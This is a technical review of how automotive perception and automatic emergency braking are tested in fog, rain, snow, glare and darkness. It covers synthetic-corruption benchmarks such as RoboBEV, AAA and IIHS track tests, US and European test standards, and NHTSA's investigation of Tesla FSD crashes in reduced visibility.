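The usual darkness filter lowers brightness and contrast and adds random noise. The darkened daylight scene still has the sun's shadows but no lit headlamps or street lights. A lit street at night is often a thousand times darker than the same street by day, and the noise and blur this causes in the camera image may affect a network more than the average brightness does.

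Glare filters add a bright bloom around a light source. They usually don't simulate the camera's automatic exposure, which darkens the rest of the image in response to a low sun.

Weather also affects lidar, so filtering only the camera images makes the test too easy for a car that uses both. The tests in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) therefore remove lidar points according to their distance to simulate fog, and add false points to simulate snow.

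### Eight kinds of damage in RoboBEV

Xie and colleagues tested 33 models in their benchmark, RoboBEV. Thirty use only cameras, and three combine cameras with lidar. The team applied eight kinds of damage to the nuScenes validation images, producing 866,736 images. Four kinds imitate weather or light, but none imitates rain. The other four are motion blur, a reduced number of colours, the loss of the same cameras throughout a scene, and the loss of random cameras from moment to moment.

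The main measure is the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of it is mean average precision, and the other half reflects errors in the position, size, heading, speed and attributes of correctly matched boxes. The table shows what share of their clear-weather NDS the 22 camera-only detectors in the main comparison kept, averaged over the three levels.

| Damage | Average of 22 detectors | Worst detector | Best detector |
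|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 35% | 14% | 59% |
| Darkness | 45% | 12% | 66% |
| Random cameras lost | 57% | 48% | 65% |
| Motion blur | 59% | 46% | 71% |
| Same cameras lost | 66% | 53% | 71% |
| Fewer colours | 69% | 56% | 80% |
| Fog | 77% | 55% | 93% |
| Extra brightness | 79% | 54% | 96% |

Snow and darkness lowered scores the most. The worst result came from a version of BEVDet that scored 40.4% on clear images and 4.9% on darkened ones. Scores fell on other tasks too. Cross View Transformers, the network that ignored its extrinsics in the CARLA sweep, dropped from an IoU of 34.8% to 17.7% in snow.

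The three levels of each type aren't equivalent across types, so the results don't establish that snow is more dangerous than fog. Xie and colleagues chose the levels so that performance would not collapse. An earlier version of the study, *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023), matches them to the five-step scale of ImageNet-C, a widely used set of damaged photographs. "Hard" fog is step 5 on that scale, but "hard" snow is step 3.

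The fog filter has settings for thickness and smoothness but none for distance, so it fades a car 10 m away as much as one 100 m away. In real fog, the near car would stay clear and the far one might vanish. The filter could therefore be too harsh on near cars and too mild on far ones.

### Two summary scores

RoboBEV sums up each detector with two numbers. The corruption error (CE) compares its shortfall from a perfect score with that of a baseline detector, DETR3D. The resilience rate (RR) compares its score on damaged images with its own score on clear ones. For one kind of damage, summing over the three levels:

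CE = Σ(1 − NDS) / Σ(1 − NDS of DETR3D)

RR = Σ NDS / (3 × NDS on clear images)

The means over all eight kinds are mCE, where lower is better, and mRR, where higher is better.

In darkness, for example, the larger BEVFormer model scores 25.2% on average and the baseline, DETR3D, scores 27.9%. BEVFormer's CE is therefore 74.8/72.1, or 104%, slightly worse than the baseline. BEVFormer scores 51.7% on clear images, so its RR is 25.2/51.7, or 49%.

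mCE and mRR can rank detectors differently. BEVFormer has a slightly better mCE than DETR3D (98% against 100%) but a much worse mRR (60% against 71%), because it starts from a higher score and loses a larger share of it. The highest mRR of any camera-only detector, 77%, belongs to a small single-frame version of BEVFormer that scores only 26% on clear images. For an engineer choosing a detector for a car, the NDS in each condition is more useful. DETR3D has a higher NDS than the larger BEVFormer in darkness and snow, despite being 9.5 points behind in clear weather.

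Averaging also hides the point at which a detector stops being usable. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) instead maps the combinations of weather and light in which each detector still meets a required score, varying both together while keeping the labelled scenes fixed.

Xie and colleagues found that detectors with an explicit step for estimating depth lost more of their score than those without one, and that their depth errors were largest in snow and darkness. Those errors are a plausible explanation for the larger losses, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Most of the depth-based detectors received smaller images, and all but one lacked the pre-training that most of the other group had. When the team gave BEVDet that pre-training, it kept 37% of its score in darkness instead of 29%, but it kept less in fog than before.

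Adding lidar helped a great deal, but BEVFusion's score still fell from 71.4% with clear images to 67.9% with darkened ones. A separately trained version that used only lidar scored 69.3%, so having dark images was worse than having none.

### RoboBEV's tests on real nights and real rain

Xie and colleagues first tested whether the filters resemble real conditions by comparing the spread of pixel brightness in filtered images with that in real bad-weather images, and found similar trends. This is weak evidence of resemblance, because in their own results pixel brightness poorly predicts how much a filter lowers detectors' scores. Motion blur barely changed pixel brightness but lowered scores by about 40%, while the brightness filter changed it a lot and lowered scores the least.

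In a second, more direct check, they trained a detector called FCOS3D on daytime images from nuScenes and tested it on night images, then trained it on dry scenes and tested it on rainy ones. They repeated both experiments with synthetic damage added to the training images. The table gives the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS).

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | With synthetic damage |
|---|---|---|---|
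| Day | Day | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| Day | Night | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Dry | Dry | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Dry | Rain | 32.0% | 33.0% |

They describe the change at night as a 45.8% improvement and take it as validation of the synthetic images, but the gain recovers only 3.9 of the roughly 30 points lost to darkness. The detector still found almost nothing at night. Its average precision was 30.5% by day and 1.6% at night, and the added training raised the night figure only to 2.7%.

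The same kind of training worked far better on synthetic tests. It recovered 58% of the performance DETR3D had lost in synthetic darkness, compared with 13% of what FCOS3D had lost at real night. The gap is only suggestive because the detectors differ, but we would expect it if networks learn to handle the filter that simulates darkness better than they learn to handle real darkness.

Even the 30-point loss may not be due entirely to darkness. At night, the average size error of FCOS3D's boxes rose from 0.26 to 0.64. The nuScenes software assigns the maximum error of 1 to any object type with no usable detections, so a rise this large would be consistent with about half of the ten types having none. FCOS3D may have missed every object of those types, or there may have been hardly any to find, which could easily happen with construction vehicles, for example. The night set is also small, with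 only 15 of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes, according to *See through the Dark* (2025).

These tests cannot show whether detectors rank in the same order in synthetic and real conditions, because only FCOS3D was tested in real ones. Xie, Kong and colleagues' code page for *RoboBEV* lists a change of city as a third real test, but the paper reports no scores for it. The page gives FCOS3D's score on darkened images as 14.7%, which is 37% of its clear score. At real night, it kept 22% of its score. The second figure comes from a detector trained only on daytime images, while ordinary nuScenes training includes 84 night scenes, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, these results don't suggest that the darkening filter exaggerates the difficulty of night driving.

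Night was also harder than rain for the nuScenes models compared in *Inverse++* (2025). These networks label the space around the car as occupied or free, and all of them lost some accuracy in real rain and considerably more at night.

### Damaged video in DRIVE-C

RoboBEV damages images taken at half-second intervals. Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, applies similar filters to continuous video, which matters for systems that track objects from frame to frame. The source material is ten clips of 4.3 seconds, recorded in Michigan with an action camera behind the windscreen, seven by day and three at night. Aher applied 12 kinds of damage at five severities, for a total of 600 damaged clips:

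- fog, rain, snow and glare
- motion blur, poor focus, an obstructed lens and low light
- sensor noise, overexposure, underexposure and heavy compression

The rain streaks slant according to the car's motion. Every damaged frame lines up exactly with its clean original, and the dataset records the settings used to produce it, so another team can reproduce any clip.

Each clip also has a sensor health score from 0 to 1, which is calculated from the severity setting. The score falls steadily as severity rises. Aher presents this as confirmation that the score is well ordered, but it follows from how the score is calculated. The score records how strong the filter was and doesn't measure how much harder the clip is for a detector.

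Aher trained a network to estimate the score from the images alone, but its estimates correlated with the true scores at only 0.34. The network did well on underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73) but failed on compression (0.09) and sensor noise (−0.16). It gave clean clips an average of just 0.38, so a car that used it to detect when its camera had become unreliable would get many false alarms.

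DRIVE-C has no labelled objects, so an evaluator can measure how a detector's output changes between clean and damaged clips but cannot check whether the output on the clean clips was right. All ten clips come from two recording sessions in dry weather and include no real rain or fog to compare with the synthetic kind.

### Which filters predicted driving failures

A filter can lower a perception score without affecting the driving, and the reverse also happens. In the braking simulation with increasing rain, for instance, the timing of a distance error could matter more than its average size. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested how 32 kinds of image change affect both perception and driving.

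The perception tests used SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel as road, car and so on, with rendered images from Virtual KITTI. The driving tests used DAVE-2, a small network that steers and sets the speed, in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. DAVE-2 drove ten roads at five intensities of each change. A run succeeded if the car reached the end within 200 seconds without leaving its lane.

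| Change to the image | SegFormer's IoU | Successful runs, Udacity | Successful runs, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered black and white pixels | 41% | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 56% | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 64% | 30% | 96% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 50% | 24% | 82% |
| Changed contrast | 66% | 90% | 52% |
| Phase scrambling | 50% | 56% | 46% |

Only a few changes did serious harm in all three tests. One was phase scrambling, which disturbs the image's pattern of spatial frequencies. Scattered pixels ruined SegFormer's labels but hardly affected the driving. Snow hardly affected the labels, but in Udacity it made DAVE-2 leave the road in 35 of 50 runs.

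Across the 31 changes with both perception and driving scores in Lambertenghi and colleagues' table, the correlation between the two is close to zero, at 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car. These figures are calculated from the table, because the paper doesn't report a correlation. Success rates in the two simulators are also only weakly correlated with each other, at 0.30. The results suggest that a filter's effect on one network is a poor guide to its effect on another. A car's own perception score could still help predict how it will drive, since the comparison here is between SegFormer and DAVE-2, which are different networks with different jobs.

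The team also chose the intensities by judgement. They strengthened each change until they could no longer make out the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five. The scale is therefore based on human vision, and the networks may be sensitive to quite different things.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained both networks further on altered images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's IoU rose from 37% to 52% in fog and from 39% to 65% in rain, while DAVE-2's success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain. Both networks also improved in normal conditions, by 5 and 14 points respectively. The extra training included new scenes or roads, and the study had no comparison group trained on the same material without the alterations, so some of the gain probably came from the greater variety of scenes or roads.

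The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, looks like a misprint. The paper's table lists seven failures before the extra training, and every other row fits a total of 14 roads, so the starting figure would be 50%. All of this weather was simulated, and the paper cautions that the gains may not carry over to real roads.

### Whether synthetic results predict real ones

Researchers in image classification were the first to study whether robustness to synthetic damage carries over to natural changes, such as photographs from a new source. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared about 200 classifiers and found that it often did not. Hendrycks and colleagues later reported a more encouraging result for some real changes, which Xie and colleagues cite. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found that a classifier's accuracy on familiar images often strongly predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar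 ones. A test with synthetic damage is therefore worth running only if it improves on the prediction that the ordinary accuracy score already gives.

The most direct evidence for driving comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), which tested about 25 networks that label every pixel of an image. All were trained on Cityscapes. Each was tested on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption at medium strength, and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The table shows how closely the networks' scores on the two tests were related.

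| Synthetic damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The first row does not justify the study's conclusion that evaluators don't need to photograph bad weather. The networks range from UNet, a design from 2015, to much newer and larger ones, and a better network tends to score higher on any test. Some of the 0.76 must reflect this general difference in quality. The study does not check whether the synthetic scores predict the ACDC scores better than plain Cityscapes scores do, which would be needed to separate out this effect.

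The individual rows are more informative because the same networks appear in each. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the two look quite different. Synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, possibly because the filter ignores distance. Its correlation of 0.35 could be chance, since there were so few networks and many were variants of one another. A frost filter, which lays a translucent picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog filter did, so a filter's name and appearance are not much help in choosing one.

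The figure for night is not as bad as it seems, because the brightness filter makes images lighter. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about filters that darken them.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong positive correlation. It compares the same synthetic damage with the same ACDC images, so it adds little independent support.

Both studies concern networks that label pixels. None of the work described here reports a comparable correlation for 3D detectors or for distance estimates, which a car needs to brake. Robustness to weather filters also does not extend to other kinds of change, as MonoViT's failure on tilted cameras showed.

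### Problems with the real images

A weak correlation can also come from the real images. ACDC's foggy images show different streets and traffic from the Cityscapes images, so a network may do badly on them for reasons unrelated to fog. Drivers also behave differently in bad weather, and fewer pedestrians are out in heavy rain.

Labels are another source of error. People labeling a foggy or dark image can overlook a distant car. If the network detects that car, the evaluator counts it as a false detection, and if the network also misses it, the miss isn't counted.

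Many real-weather datasets are also small. Foggy Driving, one of the test sets that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* lists, has only 101 images, so a few unusual scenes can change which detector scores best.

Recording the same place in different weather keeps the street, buildings and road layout constant, although the traffic still differs between visits. ACDC pairs each bad-weather image with a view of the same place in normal conditions, and CATS-V2V contains ten drives at each of ten locations in varying weather and light, according to *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. An evaluator could add synthetic fog to the clear-weather drives and check whether each detector's performance drops as much as it does in the real fog on the same road.

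## Track tests of automatic braking in rain and darkness

On a test track, a production car approaches a physical target using its own sensors, software, tyres and brakes, so the result does not depend on how well a filter or simulator imitates real conditions. Engineers can also repeat a run under nearly the same conditions. Rain is harder to arrange, so the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, simulated it with equipment carried in the car.

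### Wet glass and dry tarmac

AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) tested four 2020 crossovers: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. A pump in the cargo area sprayed one litre of water a minute over the whole windscreen, including the area in front of the camera, while the wipers ran at a medium setting. If the windscreen covers about 1 m² seen from above, a parked car would collect that much water in rain of 60 mm an hour. A moving car hits more drops, so the equivalent rainfall is lower, though still heavy.

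The road stayed dry, so the tyres gripped equally well in both sets of runs, and a difference between them points to the camera's view. On a wet road, a car might hit the target because the camera missed it or because the tyres slid, and engineers couldn't tell which from the impact speed. But the test leaves out the longer stopping distances, spray, haze and reflections of real rain. The engineers also kept the radar sensors dry, because they expected rain to have little effect on them.

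In the braking tests, each car approached a soft dummy hatchback at 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h), and the driver did not intervene. AAA planned four dry and four wet runs at each speed, but ended a set early if the first two runs produced hard impacts. It left out the Tiguan's braking results after finding that the car brakes on radar alone.

| Car | Speed | Collisions, dry windscreen | Collisions, wet windscreen | Impact speeds, wet |
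|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 40 km/h | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – |
| | 56 km/h | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 km/h |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 40 km/h | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – |
| | 56 km/h | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – |
| Toyota RAV4 | 40 km/h | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 12 and 19 km/h |
| | 56 km/h | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 5, 6 and 36 km/h |

AAA reports that 17% of wet runs at the lower speed and 33% at the higher speed ended in a collision. The 17% figure appears to count two cancelled RAV4 runs as successes, since two of the ten runs actually made ended in a collision, which is 20%. Neither average is representative of any one of the three cars. Water made no clear difference to the Enclave or the Santa Fe, but the RAV4 hit the target in five of six wet runs and none of eight dry ones. If water had no effect, the chance of all five RAV4 collisions falling among the wet runs would be about 1 in 300. But the wet runs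 always came after the dry ones, so the effect of anything else that changed over time, such as brake temperature, could be mistaken for an effect of water.

In the wet runs, the RAV4 detected the target and warned the driver at about the usual distance. In one run at 40 km/h it started braking at the usual 18 m, but too gently. In the other it did not brake until 7 m, but then braked at about 8 m/s², which confirms that the tyres had plenty of grip. In the worst 56 km/h run it again started braking at the usual distance but hit the target at 36 km/h. The system may have lost track of the target partway through the approach, although only its internal data could confirm this. Some of the early braking may have come from adaptive cruise control, which was also on.

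AAA tested lane keeping in all four cars at 72 km/h. The cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 wet runs, including all four of the Tiguan's. The RAV4 also left the lane in one dry run, so water may not explain every crossing.

The engineers then stamped a pattern of dirt and insect remains onto the glass around the cameras. No car hit the target, including the Enclave, which had touched it in two of four runs at 56 km/h with a clean, dry windscreen. Dirt is unlikely to have helped, so the difference shows how much results vary between small sets of runs. A car that avoids the target in all four runs could still have a true collision rate of about 50% in those conditions.

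### Pedestrians at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group backed by insurers, began rating pedestrian braking at night in August 2022. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* lists four of the first 23 vehicles as superior, seven as advanced and eight as basic. The other four got no credit.

More recent cars do better. In AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years approached an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They avoided it in 60% of runs at 40 km/h, compared with none in AAA's similar test in 2019. With only four cars, a single car that always fails lowers the average by 25 points, so the 60% is a poor guide to how any particular model performs.

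*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but that earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

### When reflective clothing stops a car from braking

Kidd and Spivey, both at IIHS, tested whether street lighting or more visible clothing would help. They used three 2023 SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each approached an adult dummy on a crossing at 40 km/h. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

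- black clothes
- white clothes
- black clothes with a reflective running jacket
- black clothes with 3 cm reflective strips on the limbs and major joints

Street lighting at the crossing was off, at 10 lux, or at the 20 lux that US guidance recommends. The team tested every combination with low beams and also tested black clothing with high beams.

The Mazda hit the dummy in 88% of 59 trials, the Honda in 84% of 55 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. These rates don't measure impact speed. The Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda, but it slowed by 41% on average, compared with 22% for the Honda. The overall collision rate of 59% depends on the mix of outfits and lighting, so it is not an estimate of risk on the road.

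The table gives the average speed reduction for the two cars that struggled.

| Clothing | Street lighting | Headlights | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | Low beam | 0% | 30% |
| Black | None | High beam | 40% | 68% |
| Black | 20 lux | Low beam | Some braking | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | None | Low beam | 0% | 53% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | Low beam | 0% | 62% |
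| Reflective strips | Any level | Low beam | 0% | 0% |

Reflective strips work well for human drivers because people readily recognise a walking body from the movement of a few bright bands at the wrists, knees and ankles. A camera system may depend more on the body's outline. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips broke the dummy into separate segments, so the software no longer detected a complete person. The camera's automatic exposure might also have darkened the rest of the body, but Kidd and Spivey did not test this.

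The Mazda braked for the same dummy in plain black, even without street lights, so darkness alone can't explain the result. The jacket helped the Mazda on an unlit road, but at 20 lux the car slowed less for the jacket than for plain black, so brightness alone can't explain it either. The difference at 20 lux could be chance, because each condition had at most three trials per crossing direction.

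The Subaru stopped for the strips in all but one trial, so the problem is not inherent to cameras. Its system compares the views from two cameras, which lets it measure the distance to an object without first recognising it as a person. That may be why it did so well, but one car model is not enough to tell.

In AAA's 2025 test, the dummy wore a full high-visibility outfit like those of road workers, with reflective strips on fluorescent fabric. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with it. At night, the outfit's effect depended on the car, ranging from better avoidance to complete loss of detection. The problem is therefore not limited to strips on black clothing. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the situation "untenable" and says some carmakers need to adjust their systems.

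### What the official tests vary

AAA and IIHS chose these conditions for research, but official tests have more influence on design because they decide whether a carmaker may sell a car or how many stars it gets. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 sets requirements for automatic braking. In Europe, the consumer programme Euro NCAP awards star ratings and introduced new protocols in January 2026.

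| Condition | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 80 km/h towards a stopped car, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes; up to 65 km/h towards a pedestrian | A range for each scenario, such as 10–60 km/h towards a crossing pedestrian |
| Starting gap | 12–40 m behind a car that then brakes | Varies the gap to a braking car and the pedestrian's starting point |
| Ambient light | Daylight of at least 2,000 lux; darkness of at most 0.2 lux for pedestrian tests | Day, and night with street lights; darkness of 1 lux mainly from carmakers' data |
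| Headlights | Low and high beams | Adds glare from a stopped oncoming car's low beams |
| Rain and fog | None, on a dry road | Carmakers' own data |
| Low sun | Excluded when nearly ahead of or behind the car | Carmakers' own data |

Neither programme routinely tests cars on the track in rain or low sun, which makes the results easier to reproduce but leaves braking in those conditions largely unmeasured. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), which details the track checks, includes headlamp glare but no rain, fog or sun. AAA's 2021 runs are therefore still among the few public results for production cars braking with a wet windscreen.

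Nearly all of these tests put something in front of the car that it should brake for, so a car that braked even for shadows would do well in them. The US standard has two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. These two tests can reveal an obvious fault, but they can't show how often a car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

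### The dispute over the US deadline

Almost every new light vehicle in the United States already has automatic braking, so the dispute is over how well the systems must work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge covering vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes).

NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 and gave large carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply. The industry objected that avoiding all contact at up to 100 km/h was practically impossible with available technology. It also argued that cars built to do so would brake earlier than other drivers expect and cause rear-end collisions. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA's reply that November, clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error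 in the test with a hidden pedestrian. NHTSA denied the other requests and kept the no-contact requirement.

The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), by April 2026 the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when or whether the rule would take effect.

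On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 1 September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, so the change is not final, although the title of the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests it is. In early December, the 2029 deadline still applied.

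NHTSA wants the delay because 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency's position on timing is now closer to the carmakers', and it is asking for data on whether the requirements are practicable and how often cars brake needlessly. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

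The test results show that current cars have trouble, but this doesn't mean carmakers can't fix the problem by 2029. The 2023 Subaru stopped for the dummy in the dark almost every time, though only at 40 km/h, and the standard requires more than that.

### Tuning to the test

Publishing exact test conditions lets laboratories reproduce each other's results and treats carmakers equally, but it also shows carmakers which situations earn points. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage designs that work well only for those dummies. Palao, Schram and colleagues raise the same concern about Euro NCAP's older tests in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*.

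Euro NCAP's research found that small additions to a simple scene, such as traffic cones or a parked car, could greatly reduce braking in some vehicles that scored well without them. Moderate changes to speed or impact point had little effect on performance until they left the car too little time to react. If carmakers had tuned their systems to the exact published speeds, those changes should have worsened performance too. The systems may have been tuned to empty test tracks, or they may just handle clutter badly. To distinguish between these explanations, an evaluator could test many car models on pairs of equally difficult scenes, with only one scene in each pair taken from a published protocol. Palao and colleagues' summary table covers only four vehicles, and they describe the work as exploratory.

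Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols make narrow tuning harder. One test, in which the car ahead brakes, used to have four variants and now covers 11 speed combinations and seven impact points. The protocols also add small changes to a standard scene, called robustness layers. For example, a pedestrian may start 3 m from the impact point instead of 4 m. For layers like this one, which affect timing and movement, the carmaker predicts the result, and the laboratory checks the prediction with one randomly chosen layer per scenario.

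The instructions for the track checks are also public, including the 7, 12 and 23 cm diameters of the roadside poles. A carmaker can practice every check, but preparing for dozens of variations comes closer to improving the system in general than preparing for four does.

Euro NCAP checks weather and clothing less closely. Carmakers support their claims about rain, fog, low sun and the target's appearance with their own data, and Euro NCAP does not plan to verify these claims on the track. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the assessment is not fully independent. Together, the robustness layers are worth about 10% of the score in each category that uses them, so a car that copes poorly with variation can still earn a moderate to good rating.

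For rain and low sun, a carmaker mainly has to show that the braking function stays available, and some loss of performance is acceptable. Availability is a weak criterion for braking. In AAA's test, the RAV4's system was available, warned the driver and braked in every wet run, but the car still hit the target in five runs out of six.

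## The US investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

In AAA's wet runs, the RAV4 at least warned its driver at about the usual distance. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software appears to have warned the driver too late or not at all. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, and it detects what is ahead using only cameras. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

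A standing federal order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving systems such as Tesla's FSD. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four of Tesla's reports described cars that crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The notice opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024.

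On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. The opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, involving one death and one injury in total, and six more incidents that may be related. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not their owners regularly use it.

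The alleged defect also became more specific. In 2024, NHTSA asked whether FSD reacts appropriately to poor visibility. It now asks whether FSD's degradation detection system recognises when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warns the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

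FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in "each of these crashes". The phrase seems to refer to crashes identified through Tesla's answers, so it may not cover all nine.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the pedestrian's death, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. That is a weak defence, since the update probably wouldn't have changed the other six. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, but has not yet concluded that either version is defective.

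### A degraded image and a late warning

In the failure under investigation, the camera loses information to glare, fog or dust, and the software may then not detect the loss soon enough for the driver to act.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in fog that cuts visibility to 60 m. A driver who takes 2 s to respond to an alert covers 50 m before braking. If the alert comes only when a stopped car emerges from the fog, 10 m remain, and even braking at 8 m/s², the driver hits it at about 78 km/h. An alert 5 s earlier would give the driver time to slow to 65 km/h, and at that speed a driver who takes 2 s to respond can still stop within 60 m. A useful warning therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle comes into view.

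A sweep that scores only detection accuracy can't measure whether a system detects falling visibility and alerts the driver. Two systems that each find 40% of stopped cars at a given fog density would get the same score, even if one alerts the driver as the fog thickens and the other carries on at full speed. The evaluator would also have to record when visibility fell, when the system detected the change and when the driver got the alert, much as Cai and Koutsoukos timed their rain alarm.

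The second step can fail without any fault in the driving network. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* describes a recall of cars with its newer computer. The network that detects a blinded camera was not scheduled to run on the door-pillar cameras when the owner had FSD switched off, a fault that no test of the network's accuracy would have found. Tesla's simpler steering functions still worked, but they could not detect that one of those cameras was blind. UN rules require an alert and a block on lane changes in that situation.

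Making the detector more sensitive would also produce more false alarms. Suppose the cameras are dangerously degraded in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. False alarms are one possible reason, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the decision.

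A warning also works only if the driver is ready to act on it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video claiming that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In a 2025 email, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, objected to a planned feature that she feared would encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

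### The July request and the August deadline

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for records, due by 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond fully. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) limits the investigation to conditions the car cannot clear for itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside it, because the car has wipers and headlights, so the case provides little evidence about the wet windscreens and unlit crossings in the track tests.

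On 5 August, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The table shows some of the requests with their final deadlines.

| Records requested | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Monthly mileage since July 2024, by driving mode and car model | 12 August |
| Time from the first appearance of fog, glare or dust to recognition, alert and handover | 12 August |
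| Detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | 12 August |
| Correct and false decisions by two versions of the degradation detector | 12 August |
| Everything behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" | 23 September |
| Alerts, software version, impact speed, logs and video for each crash | 23 September |
| Changes made to reduce false alarms and needless braking | 23 September |

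The public record does not appear to show whether Tesla met the September deadline, and NHTSA had apparently announced no recall by early December. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) describes the investigation as still open on 5 December, but the article is AI-generated and is weak evidence. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

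### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing the forward radar from its cars in 2021 and the short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Musk's main argument is that a second sensor can make the system less safe when the two sensors' readings conflict. A bridge 5 m above the road and 150 m ahead is less than 2° above the horizontal, and a simple radar that measures height poorly may report it as an obstacle in the lane. If the camera shows a clear road, software that follows the radar will brake hard for the bridge, but the radar is useless if the software always follows the camera instead.

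Musk wrote in messages that Electrek published that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, then abandoned it for the same reason.

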